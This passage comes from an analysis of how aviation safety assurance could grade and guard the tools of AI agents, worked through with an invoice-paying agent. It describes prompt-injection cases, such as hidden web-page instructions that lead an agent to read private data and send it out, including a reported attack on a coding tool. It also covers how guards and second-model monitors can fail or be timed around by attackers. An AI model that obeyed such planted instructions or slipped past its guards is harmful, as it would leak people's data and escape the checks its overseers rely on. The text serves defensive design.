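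The statistics suit the accounts agent less well. The method makes slightly altered versions of an input, records how confident the model is in its best wrong answer, and uses a bell curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. When researchers added typing errors to text for language models, the confidence scores often didn't follow a bell curve. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate, but Levy and Perl accept that such results can't support a formal certificate. For the payment tool, an error of 0.17 points would be 17 times the target of 0.01%.

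The last step, extending the result from individual inputs to a whole category, also needs far more data than counting failures does. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, this takes ln 20 / (2 × 0.0001²), or about 150 million samples, while counting failures takes 30,000 failure-free payments. Their worked case, a car's automatic braking system, is a proof of concept and doesn't certify a real vehicle.

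### The cost of the evidence

One objection is that this testing is too slow for software that changes every week. Hsu and colleagues note that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and that teams at the payments company Stripe continuously create and modify theirs. If each change required 30,000 trials, most of these agents would never be ready to use.

Obtaining realistic invoices and deciding whether each payment was right would take longer than running the trials. At one minute each, 30,000 trials would take 500 hours one after another, or five hours if 100 copies of the agent worked at once. The accounts office could replay last year's 50,000 invoices without sending any money, and compare the agent's payments with those the clerks made. But if the payments differed in 1% of 30,000 cases and each difference took ten minutes to investigate, the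 staff would need 50 hours. Doing that every week would occupy more than one full-time employee.

Later rounds would take less work, because the staff would have to investigate only new differences. However, if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same tests, the results become weaker evidence about invoices it hasn't seen, so the company would need to keep replacing some of the tests. Testing also delays updates, which may fix dangerous faults. If a company spends a month testing such an update, its agent keeps the fault for that month.

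The main reply is that only a few tools need the top levels. Li and colleagues gave high grades to very few of the tools they studied. In the accounts office, only payments need 30,000 trials once the company has narrowed web access and email. The company could update the agent that reads files and drafts messages every week, and run payments on a separate agent whose model it changes twice a year. This depends on grading permissions separately. If the company graded the whole agent by its worst tool, as the TrustX framework does, it might have to retest everything at the payment tool's level after changing how the agent reads price lists.

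TrustX considers a similar objection, that a strict classification could discourage useful but risky products. It argues that flagging risks early helps developers build safeguards, and that stricter governance leads to better innovation in the long run. That may be true, but TrustX gives no figures for what its controls cost or how many failures they prevent.

Companies can also reuse evidence across agents. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could verify a platform's common controls once, for instance that no agent on it can reach data outside its authorised context. Agents built on the platform could then rely on that result and would need only self-reported Profiles, unless their own risks required more. But a fault in the shared controls would undermine the evidence for every agent at once. Companies can also reuse evidence about a guard for a single tool. The program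 that enforces the €500 limit doesn't change when the model does, so the company can keep its evidence about the limit.

The reply is much weaker for agents with general-purpose tools, because what the agent might do with them must be reassessed for each new model. If such an agent runs on a computer that holds the bank credentials, moving the credentials to another computer would take far less work than repeating the tests.

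## One language model behind every tool

The accounts agent's tools now range from level B to level D, but the same language model operates all five. It decides which file to read, what to write to a supplier and whom to pay. If it picks the wrong account number, testing the payment software more carefully won't help. Aviation's own rules make this a serious objection to grading tools separately:

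1. Separate levels make sense only if an error in a less critical function can't cause a failure in a more critical one.
2. In an AI agent, one model chooses every tool call and writes its arguments.
3. In aviation, software that serves several functions must meet the strictest level among them, unless the developers have partitioned it.
4. So a single level A tool makes the whole model level A.
5. Nobody can currently develop a language model to level A.

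If all this is right, no agent can have a level A tool. The fifth step also holds for level B, so the accounts agent would lose its payment tool.

### Partitioning an agent

Partitioning keeps programs apart so that a fault in one can't reach another. An aircraft computer might run both the cabin lighting and the brakes. If the partition stops the lighting program from overwriting the braking program's memory or using up its processor time, developers can give the lighting program a lower criticality level than the braking program. The software that maintains the partition needs the level of the most critical program it protects.

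A language model has no internal boundary between tasks. It works from a single text that may contain an email, a price list and the details of the next payment. If the agent answers one freelancer and then pays another with a similar name, the first freelancer's account number is still in that text and could end up in the payment order. Telling the model to keep the two tasks separate adds an instruction to the text but doesn't create a boundary.

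The company can create a partition outside the model by running two agents, one that reads mail and drafts replies but has no access to the bank, and one that only makes payments. Both can use the same model, because the model's criticality level in each agent depends on what its errors could do there. In the mail agent, the worst error is a badly chosen message, so the model needs only level D.

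Splitting the agent works only if very little passes between the two agents. If the first one reads the invoices and tells the second whom to pay, its misreadings lead to wrong payments, so it needs level B as well. The split puts less of the work under level B, but a language model still chooses the payments.

### Why a language model can't follow DO-178C

At level A, developers have to trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code, and trace the code back to the requirements. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts as a fault even if it works correctly. For the brake computer, an engineer can point to the lines that release a locked wheel and to the requirement that calls for them.

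Developers write the training program, but a language model's behaviour comes from the huge set of numbers that training produces. The model has no line of code for a requirement such as "pay only invoices that are due", and nobody can match the numbers to individual requirements. Zietsman adds that models usually generate words partly at random, so the same invoice could lead to a different payment on a second run. Developers can reduce the randomness, but that doesn't make the model's decisions easier to trace to requirements.

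Structural coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a network plays some part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Level A required four tests of the automatic braking rule to show that each condition mattered, but almost any input to a neural network would satisfy the measure, and the testers would learn nothing from it.

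Testers also cannot try every input. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network whose input is a picture of only 8 by 16 pixels. If each pixel could take 256 shades, there would be 256^128 possible pictures, or about 10^308. A 1,000-word email using a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^4000 possible versions, most of them nonsense, and the agent may read many documents for one task.

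Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. Zietsman describes how engineers working on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, compare a neural network with a table of correct advice over the whole range of inputs. Even that proof depends on assumptions such as perfect sensors. It also requires a table of correct answers, and nobody has one that lists the right payment for every possible invoice.

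### Certifying the instructions instead

Zietsman accepts that these requirements can't apply to the model and proposes applying them to the documents that govern it, such as company policies and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any task). These texts are fixed, so a reviewer can check them before the agent starts work.

Under the proposal, each instruction needs a stated way of checking that the agent followed it. The document must also specify what evidence would be good enough and when the document itself stops being valid. Zietsman takes the last idea from aviation's rules for the software tools that engineers use in certification. If such a tool or its surroundings change, the engineers have to show that the earlier approval still applies.

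A system prompt that only told the accounts agent to "pay approved suppliers promptly" would not specify what counts as a correct payment, who checks payments, or when the prompt expires. A better prompt would define a correct payment as one that matches an unpaid invoice and the supplier's record. It would name the clerk who checks payments against both each evening, and it would expire whenever the bank changed its limits or the developer changed the model.

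Zietsman had language models rate 34 governing documents against a seven-point checklist. Thirty-two scored below 3.5, and none gave any condition under which it would expire. Zietsman wrote the checklist, and acknowledges that using it to find a gap doesn't validate it. Nobody has yet shown that agents with higher-scoring documents make fewer mistakes. The result on expiry is more convincing than the overall scores because it depends less on the raters' judgement.

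Better documents would give testers something definite to test against when an agent's requirements are otherwise vague. But Zietsman concedes that a model can ignore a complete and well-written prompt, so certifying the prompt doesn't give the model an assurance level.

### What aviation accepts from machine learning

Aviation regulators are working on a different kind of evidence for software that developers train rather than write line by line. The European Union's regulator, EASA, calls it learning assurance. Developers still have to find and correct errors, but they look mainly in the data and the training. They have to show that the data are correct and represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that the trained model performs well on data that weren't used in training.

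EASA scales these demands to the assurance level, as DO-178C does, but it currently accepts no learned components at level A or B. It also doesn't let developers lower the level of one part inside a learned component on the grounds that another part backs it up.

EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules. It proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the regulator was moving toward this step.

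The industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The drafting committee planned to publish it in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

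| Work | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper (2024) | Models trained on labelled examples, up to level C, and on unlabelled data, at level D | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, language models, and systems with full authority to act |
| NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists people or works in a team with them | Rules for particular areas of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first edition | Models trained on labelled examples that don't change in use, up to level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, security and human factors |
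| Paul and colleagues | An imaginary level A system that uses networks trained on labelled examples | Other kinds of training, and evidence from a real aircraft |

A language model would meet one condition of the draft standard, because its parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, but it would fail the others. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of unlabelled text, and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a later edition. EASA mentions large language models only as a topic for future editions of its guidance.

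The FAA has started with individual cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies with the rules at level D. This shows that a regulator can accept a neural network, but this one only gives advice, and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

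Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. That approach would suit the accounts office better, since a company that rents a model can test it but usually can't inspect its training.

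### A neural network at level A

In work sponsored by the FAA, Paul and colleagues examined the hardest case, a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed that it needed level A. Three cameras feed three neural networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A flight computer combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

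They replaced DO-178C's objectives for the networks with an argument that the software has three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for unconventional software:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

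Innocuity is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can separate the parts that the requirements call for from the rest. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to an accident. Requirements on either the network or the equipment that receives its output must then address each one. In the runway system, for example, the flight computer has to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row.

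That rule wouldn't catch a mistake all three networks made together. On test images taken at night, the network's average squared error was four to six times as high as in other conditions. If all three subsystems used this network, they could make similar mistakes in the dark and still agree. Paul and colleagues offer the three networks only as a simple example and leave open how to estimate a network's failure probability and how to detect its failures in operation. Their report, which isn't FAA policy, describes what a developer would have to prove about a level A network but doesn't prove it for any network.

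It would be even harder to show that a language model's extra abilities are harmless. The office needs the model to pay invoices, but the model can also negotiate prices, write programs and imitate the chief executive. The company can't remove these abilities, so it has to make them harmless from outside the model, by withholding tools and checking tool calls before they run.

### A strict guard around a less strict model

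*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, a 2023 paper by Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues at BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, examines how aircraft designers could do this for neural networks. In one established design, a simple monitor checks a complex component and can disconnect it. The monitor gets level A and the complex component level C, in line with SAE's rules for independent components.

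This design assumes that losing the function is less serious than performing it wrongly. The accounts office fits that assumption well, because a clerk can make any payment the guard blocks. But the guard can't block too many. If it wrongly stopped one payment in 20, the clerk would have ten a day to deal with.

For a level A function, Fenn and colleagues list three conditions:

1. The learned component must itself reach at least level C, and the designers can claim this reduction only once.
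2. The monitor must detect every dangerous failure of the component in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the component may disable the monitor.

They think designers could meet the third condition by isolating the monitor, but doubt whether the first two are feasible for neural networks. The first condition is a particular problem for a language model, which has nothing equivalent to the low-level requirements and source code that developers check at level C.

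The accounts agent's payments need only level B. SAE's rules would allow a guard at level B and a model at level D, where tests could provide much of the evidence. The FAA has already accepted a neural network at level D, although a far simpler one. The shared-model objection is therefore easier to answer with a guard for a level B tool than for a level A one. A clerk also reviews the payments, but the company couldn't use that review to lower the model to level E, because it has already used its one reduction.

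This reduction is justified only if the guard is reliable, and the easiest mistake is to give it the wrong inputs. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for €48 as €480 and sends the guard both the payment order and the "invoice amount". The guard allows the payment because the two figures match, but both come from the model's misreading. The guard should instead take the amount from an order that a member of staff entered. Fenn and colleagues similarly argue that software that prepares data for a monitor needs the same level as the monitor. If one scanning program reads invoices for both the agent and the guard, it needs level B too.

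The guard must also fail separately from the model. It should run where the agent's code can't alter it, and if it crashes, payments should stop. Running the guard on a separate computer doesn't protect against a shared mistake in the requirements. If the person who writes both the system prompt and the guard forgets about foreign currencies, the model and the guard may both accept a payment of £500 as within the €500 limit.

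Finally, someone must be able to write down the guard's rule and check that the program follows it. Fenn and colleagues warn that many monitors for spotting unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. If a monitor becomes as complex as the component it checks, it may be just as hard to assure. They find compelling the evidence that simple monitors work in aviation, and cite a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its designers could define the danger in terms of height, speed and terrain, but comparable measurements don't exist for everything an office agent does.

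### Payments, recipients and meaning

A cap on payments is easy to check. The guard compares the amount with €500 and the day's total with €100,000. Testers can try €499.99, €500 and €500.01, a negative amount, another currency, and two orders that arrive at the same moment when the daily limit has room for only one. Developers could meet all of DO-178C's level B objectives for such a short program.

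But the cap doesn't stop the agent from paying when nothing is due, so the payment tool stayed at level B. The model's own level could drop to D only if the guard also checked that each payment matches an unpaid order for the same supplier and amount. That rule is simple as long as staff record their orders somewhere the agent can't edit. A bill without an order, such as one for emergency repairs, would have to go to a clerk.

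A list of approved email recipients is only partly checkable, because a program can confirm that an address is on the list but not that the message should go to it. If the agent sends one freelancer's invoice to another, both addresses are approved, and the guard allows the same failure that put unrestricted email at level B. The guard could compare each attachment's owner with the recipient, using records that the agent can't change, and search the message for anything that looks like an account number. It would still miss an account number written out in words, or a remark that another freelancer charges half as much.

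No simple rule can determine whether a message is misleading. Suppose a manager has approved half of a supplier's invoice, and the agent writes that "your invoice has been through approval". The sentence is arguably true, but the supplier will probably expect the full amount. To catch this, a guard would have to check the message against the manager's decision and predict what the supplier is likely to infer. The office can avoid the problem by restricting the agent to templates, but then the agent no longer writes the messages.

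The same problem arises with code. A guard can confirm that a program has no network connection, but it can't generally confirm that the program adds up the right rows. The company could have its accounting software recalculate each total and compare the two, but this works only for totals that the software can produce, and the office has little need for an agent to write code for those. For any other analysis, either a person has to check the result or the model itself has to meet level C, the level assigned to the code tool.

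### A second language model as the guard

Where no simple rule exists, a company could use the model's reported confidence to decide which actions to check, for instance by sending a clerk any payment about which the model reports low confidence. Fenn and colleagues consider a similar design for self-driving cars, in which the software replaces an uncertain estimate with a cautious one. Both designs fail when the model is wrong but reports high confidence. For example, an agent that has mixed up two suppliers with similar names may still report high confidence in the payment.

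A second language model could also review each message, program or payment. It could judge whether an email is misleading, which no short program can do. Suppose the first model gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the second misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, one payment in 100,000 is wrong and still gets through.

The two models may not fail independently, because they may have learned from much of the same text and may read the same badly scanned invoice. Suppose that one in ten of the first model's errors comes from an invoice that the second model also gets wrong. Then about one wrong payment in 9,000 gets through, 11 times as many as the first calculation suggested. Butler and Finelli identified this problem with programs written by separate teams, and it is probably worse for models that one company developed by similar methods. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, all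 three language models may have made the same mistake about every run in the top severity level.

The company would struggle to measure how often the second model misses an error. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, the company would need about 300 of the first model's real errors, and the second model would have to catch them all. At one error per 1,000 payments, collecting them would take 300,000 payments, or six years of the office's work. The testers could invent errors instead, but they would probably invent ones that people notice rather than ones that fool both models.

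Using a checker from another developer should help, and so should giving it different information, such as the supplier's record instead of the first model's summary. Asking it a narrow question, such as whether two account numbers match, is also safer than asking whether a payment looks right, though an ordinary program could compare the numbers. None of these measures shows that the models fail independently, which SAE's rules require before a component's level can be lowered. The company can still use a second model to catch mistakes, but it should set the first model's level as if the second weren't there.

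## Harm from combinations of low-level tools

The hazard assessment of the accounts agent covered each tool separately. This works only if the agent can't do more harm by combining tools than by using any one of them alone.

Suppose a department head has an assistant agent with three tools. An assessor who takes them one at a time might grade them like this:

- **Reading files on a private drive:** the agent may open the wrong file and write a poor summary, but nothing leaves the company. This is minor, level D.
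- **Reading outside web pages:** the agent may rely on an out-of-date page. This is also minor.
- **Sending messages:** the agent may send a confusing message or pick the wrong recipient. If it has no private data to put in the message, this is minor too.

With all three tools, the agent can open a web page where a stranger has planted instructions, read the staff's bank details from the drive, and send them to an address given on the page. On the scales suggested earlier, exposing many people's bank details is hazardous, so three level D tools together allow a level B failure. The agent could also expose the details by mistake, for instance by pasting a table of them into a message because it seemed relevant.

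Every tool in this example works as its developer intended, so testing each one more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem. Checking each call against that tool's own policy wouldn't either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) argues that this gap affects any system in which an agent chains tool calls.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a similar leak that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Google's coding tool Antigravity. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page. The agent collected passwords and code from the user's files, then sent them out by visiting a malicious site.

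The accounts agent's assessment gave web fetching level B because the agent might look up freelancers' account numbers online. This risk came from a combination of tools, since the agent knew those numbers only because it could also read invoices. An assessor who rates tools one at a time may miss such a link.

### What the FAA asks about combinations

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA warns that failure conditions graded minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. It asks engineers to examine each function alongside the other functions of the same system and related functions of other systems. Engineers may assess systems separately if the connections between them are few and simple. Otherwise, the FAA recommends starting from the whole aircraft and working down, and looking for resources that several systems share.

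Even where a function's failure would be minor or have no safety effect, the FAA wants an appraisal establishing that the function is independent of others. A company that gives a file reader level D without considering what else the agent can do has therefore left out part of aviation's method.

Failures are also more likely to combine in an agent than across an aircraft's independent systems, because one model chooses every tool call. If the model misinterprets its task, that one error can lead it both to read the file and to send the message.

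### Why agents have more combinations to check

An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 1,140 groups of three. Assessing the groups of three alone would take 190 hours at ten minutes each. Order matters too, since a message the agent sends before opening a private file can't contain anything from that file. Counting each order separately gives 6,840 sequences of three different tools, and an agent can also use the same tool twice.

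Users connect new tools after the assessment. Adding one tool to a set of 20 creates 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers note that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than any one server. No server's developer can assess this risk in advance.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often components that are harmless alone become risky together. They downloaded from a public registry 1,520 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent new abilities. They searched each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. Individually, 651 skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22% of the 211,575 possible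 pairs of those skills did.

Most of these matches were false alarms. Two language models and a human auditor reviewed 200 of them, and Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 18% of all matches are real risks. With a further assumption about how the matches overlap, that comes to about 8,600 pairs, or 4% of all pairs. They examined only pairs, so they would have missed any danger that needs three skills.

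An agent that can do something harmful won't necessarily do it. Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a suspicious program. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded it in all 39 trials and usually ran it, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded it but didn't run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. However, a model's restraint wouldn't lower the severity grade of the tool combination.

Tools can also influence each other in ways that a list of capabilities wouldn't show. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested how one skill's output affects the use of the next. In one test, a skill that could only search supplied the target for a skill that could act on it. The combination led to harm in 33.6% of trials, compared with almost none for the skills alone. The large gap is unsurprising because they designed the skills so that neither contained the whole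 attack. In another test, advisory comments from an earlier skill raised the share of risky requests that the agent approved from 15.7% to 27.0%. For example, an agent can mistake a remark that a request "appears documented" for permission.

### Rules about combinations of capabilities

Assessors can avoid checking every group of tools if a few properties account for most of the danger. Willison (2025) named three in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. A single server may provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's server for agents, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish what it had read.

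Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation. Property C includes payments and deletions. Willison's version leaves these out because it concerns only data theft.

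Before the company narrowed the accounts agent's tools, they would have had these properties:

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reading | Suppliers' invoices | Freelancers' bank details | No |
| Web fetching | Any public page | No | A web address can carry data out |
| Sandboxed code | No | Copies of the spreadsheets | No |
| External email | No | No | Messages to anyone |
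| Invoice payment | No | The bank account | Payments |

File reading and web fetching are together enough to give the agent all three properties, although neither tool changes anything. The table required 15 judgements, and a table for 20 tools would require 60, far fewer than the number of possible tool combinations.

Fixed web addresses and email templates block two ways for data to leak, but the agent still reads strangers' invoices and makes payments. Meta's rule would therefore require a person to approve about 200 payments a day, unless the guard that matches payments to staff orders counts as reliable validation. Meta concedes that some background work won't fit the rule easily.

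A company can remove whichever property the agent needs least. In Meta's example, a company could let an email assistant read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. Because the order of actions matters, an agent can also change properties during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

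In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule but objected to a diagram that labelled any combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things might do harm without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". To apply Ayzenberg's reading of property B, a company needs severity grades that show which systems matter.

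*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler proposal by Tim Kellogg. Developers mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, and the agent avoids mixing the two. However, a company couldn't rely on each tool's own level to decide which actions are critical. The assistant's messaging tool is only level D by itself, so it wouldn't be marked blue, and the rule would allow the leak.

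These rules cover only the combinations that their designers thought of. Meta also says that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An assistant that reads only trusted files and sends messages has only properties B and C, but it could still send the bank details to the wrong person.

### Working back from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, covers mistakes as well as attacks. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain its premise that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that work as designed. An STPA analysis has four stages:

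1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes people, teams, programs and AI agents among the possible controllers.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, be wrong in the circumstances, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon.
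4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command and write constraints to prevent it.

The third stage helps analysts find combinations because it considers the circumstances of a command. Sending a message is usually harmless, but it is unsafe if the message contains private data that the recipient has no right to see. Analysts can also apply STPA to a system already in use, so the company could repeat the analysis when somebody connects a new tool.

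*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, update an event and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent has not been attacked, but it moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

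Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update. After deciding which losses matter enough to prevent, the developers write requirements and turn them into rules that software can check:

- **A rule on data flow:** event details are private to the people attending, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must not contain data that is private from its recipient.
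- **A rule on the sequence of tools:** after each update to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

Applying these rules requires information on what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels for these three properties compulsory in the Model Context Protocol. Software outside the agent would intercept each call. It could block a forbidden flow, require a missing step, allow a safe flow, or ask the user about an unclear one. For example, it would block private data from being sent to an outside address but ask the user if a label was "unsure".

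Such rules can conflict with the agent's task. One cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues suggest forbids the agent from sending email after it has listed calendar events. But the agent probably has to list events to find a clash, and then has to email the attendees. Their more flexible option hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Doshi and colleagues evaluated the approach only as a formal model in the Alloy language. The analysis software checked every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants under the rules. The researchers haven't yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The result also depends on correct labels. If the calendar's server marked the appointment's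 title as public, the rules wouldn't stop the agent from leaking it.

STPA also takes a lot of work. When Tetteh and colleagues had language models draft the analyses, the drafts listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. In one test, they asked models to analyse the drafting tool itself and checked the results for 29 safety principles. A stronger pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15, so an automated draft may be incomplete.

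### Adding up scores over a graph

*Recursive Governance* gives each agent a single score and then tracks how agents depend on one another. Every tool has a weight: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for a reversible write and 5 for an irreversible one. The tool score T is the sum of these weights, up to a maximum of 20. The agent's risk score R also depends on its impact I, from 1 to 10, and its autonomy A, from 1 to 5:

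R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest.

The paper applies the formula to an invented inventory of 17 agents at a financial institution. One agent only searches documents but has 60 read-only tools. Simply adding the weights to I × A would give it 2 + 30 = 32, higher than three agents in the middle tier, including one that values collateral. The bounded formula gives it 9.2, in the lowest tier. However, the paper's claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier is too strong. The agent that reports on the institution's capital would score 24 without tools, in the middle tier, but its tools raise its score to 29, in the top tier.

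Bounding the sum doesn't help identify a dangerous combination. If sending a message counts as an irreversible write, the assistant's three tools have a total weight of 6.5, the same as 13 internal lookups. Removing the assistant's access to private files would prevent the leak but lower R by only 0.2. An assessor could raise the impact score instead, but only after noticing that the leak was possible.

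The graph links agents that use each other's output. If an agent fails its tests, software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the simulation, the agent that executes trades failed, the six agents that depended on it stopped, and the other ten kept running. The blocking rule determines this result, so the simulation is not evidence that real failures spread the same way. The rule could still help the accounts office if the office used separate agents for mail and payments. If the mail agent failed its tests after an update, the software would stop the payment agent too.

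A similar graph of tools wouldn't solve the problem of combinations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two safe sets of capabilities can together reach a forbidden capability, and that a graph with links only between pairs can't express this. A link from file reading to messaging would imply that either tool could lead to the leak, but the agent needs both. The company could add a point for "has both", but someone would first have to identify the combination.

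### Giving a level to a combined failure

STPA can identify harmful combinations of tools, but it can't replace severity grading. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, so it doesn't dismiss a hazard because it seems unlikely, and neither does aviation's method. However, STPA produces a list of constraints without setting how much evidence the company needs to show that each one holds. Doshi and colleagues leave developers to match the rules to the risks they will accept. A company with 183 unsafe commands would still need to decide which constraints need an independent reviewer and 30,000 trials, and severity classes give it a basis for deciding.

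If the company graded only losses and dropped the levels for individual tools, as a supporter of STPA might suggest, it might have to test how the assistant reads web pages as strictly as it tests payments. The assistant's leak would be hazardous, and all three tools could contribute to it, so each could inherit level B.

The company would spend less if it gave the high level to a guard that blocks the combination. For example, a guard could record when the assistant opens a private file and then block web requests and messages to outsiders for the rest of the session. The guard would need level B. If it were independent of the model and the tools, SAE's rules would allow the tools to stay at level D. The company would still need to grade each tool for failures that involve no other tool, such as paying an invoice twice.

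An assessor could therefore grade the tools first, use STPA to look for combined failures, and grade those failures by the same severity classes. Between assessments, simple capability rules could screen new tools. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond to compare a new skill with those already installed, though it covers only ten forbidden combinations. If a new tool completed one of them, the software could keep the tool out of the session until an assessor had reviewed it. The software should do the same with any tool that has no labels.

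## Attackers and deliberate misuse

The tests proposed for the payment tool measure how often the agent makes mistakes on ordinary invoices, so they don't cover the invoices a fraudster would send. The FAA's definition of external events leaves out "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", so a company can't use the FAA's probability limits to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

### Failures that someone chooses

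Suppose the agent pays any invoice with a certain unusual layout, even if the company ordered nothing, and that one in 100,000 ordinary invoices has this layout. At 50,000 payments a year, the company can expect the mistake once every two years, at a cost of up to €500. But a dishonest supplier who discovers the layout can use it on every invoice. Unless a guard compares payments with orders, 200 such invoices would cost the company €100,000 in a day, and only the bank's limit would prevent a larger loss.

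The 30,000 trials required at level B would probably miss such a rare fault. If no honest supplier uses the layout, no number of randomly sampled real invoices would reveal it.

An attacker can also invalidate the risk calculation for backups. If a guard is down for one hour in every 1,000, or almost nine hours a year, a random error is unlikely to fall in those hours. An attacker who can tell when the guard is down will wait until then, so the guard no longer reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000.

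Severity grading works mostly the same way for deliberate misuse as for faults, because a €500,000 loss is equally bad either way. However, the assessor has to assume that whoever receives the money or data is hostile, and so won't return a payment as an honest supplier would if it were sent by mistake. The assessor also can't dismiss a combination of circumstances as a coincidence if somebody could arrange it, such as a burst of false invoices during the week when the clerk who checks payments is on holiday.

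### Security levels in aviation and industry

Aviation handles electronic attacks through a separate process. When the standards body EUROCAE announced its guidance on the subject, *ED-203A Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), it explained that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". The FAA similarly found its airworthiness rules inadequate for these threats in a proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). The inadequate rules include the one that the severity classes and probability limits are based on.

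The FAA has set security conditions for individual aircraft designs since 2009, beginning with the Boeing 787. Manufacturers have had to keep out unauthorised users, prevent malicious changes to systems needed for safe flight, and maintain both protections in service.

The main process document is ED-202A, which RTCA publishes as DO-326A. European guidance that accepts it, EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020), sets out the assessment roughly as follows:

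1. The engineers describe the security environment and list the assets that need protection.
2. They trace the paths by which an attacker could reach each asset.
3. They assess how an attack would affect safety.
4. They judge how difficult the attack would be, given the existing protections.
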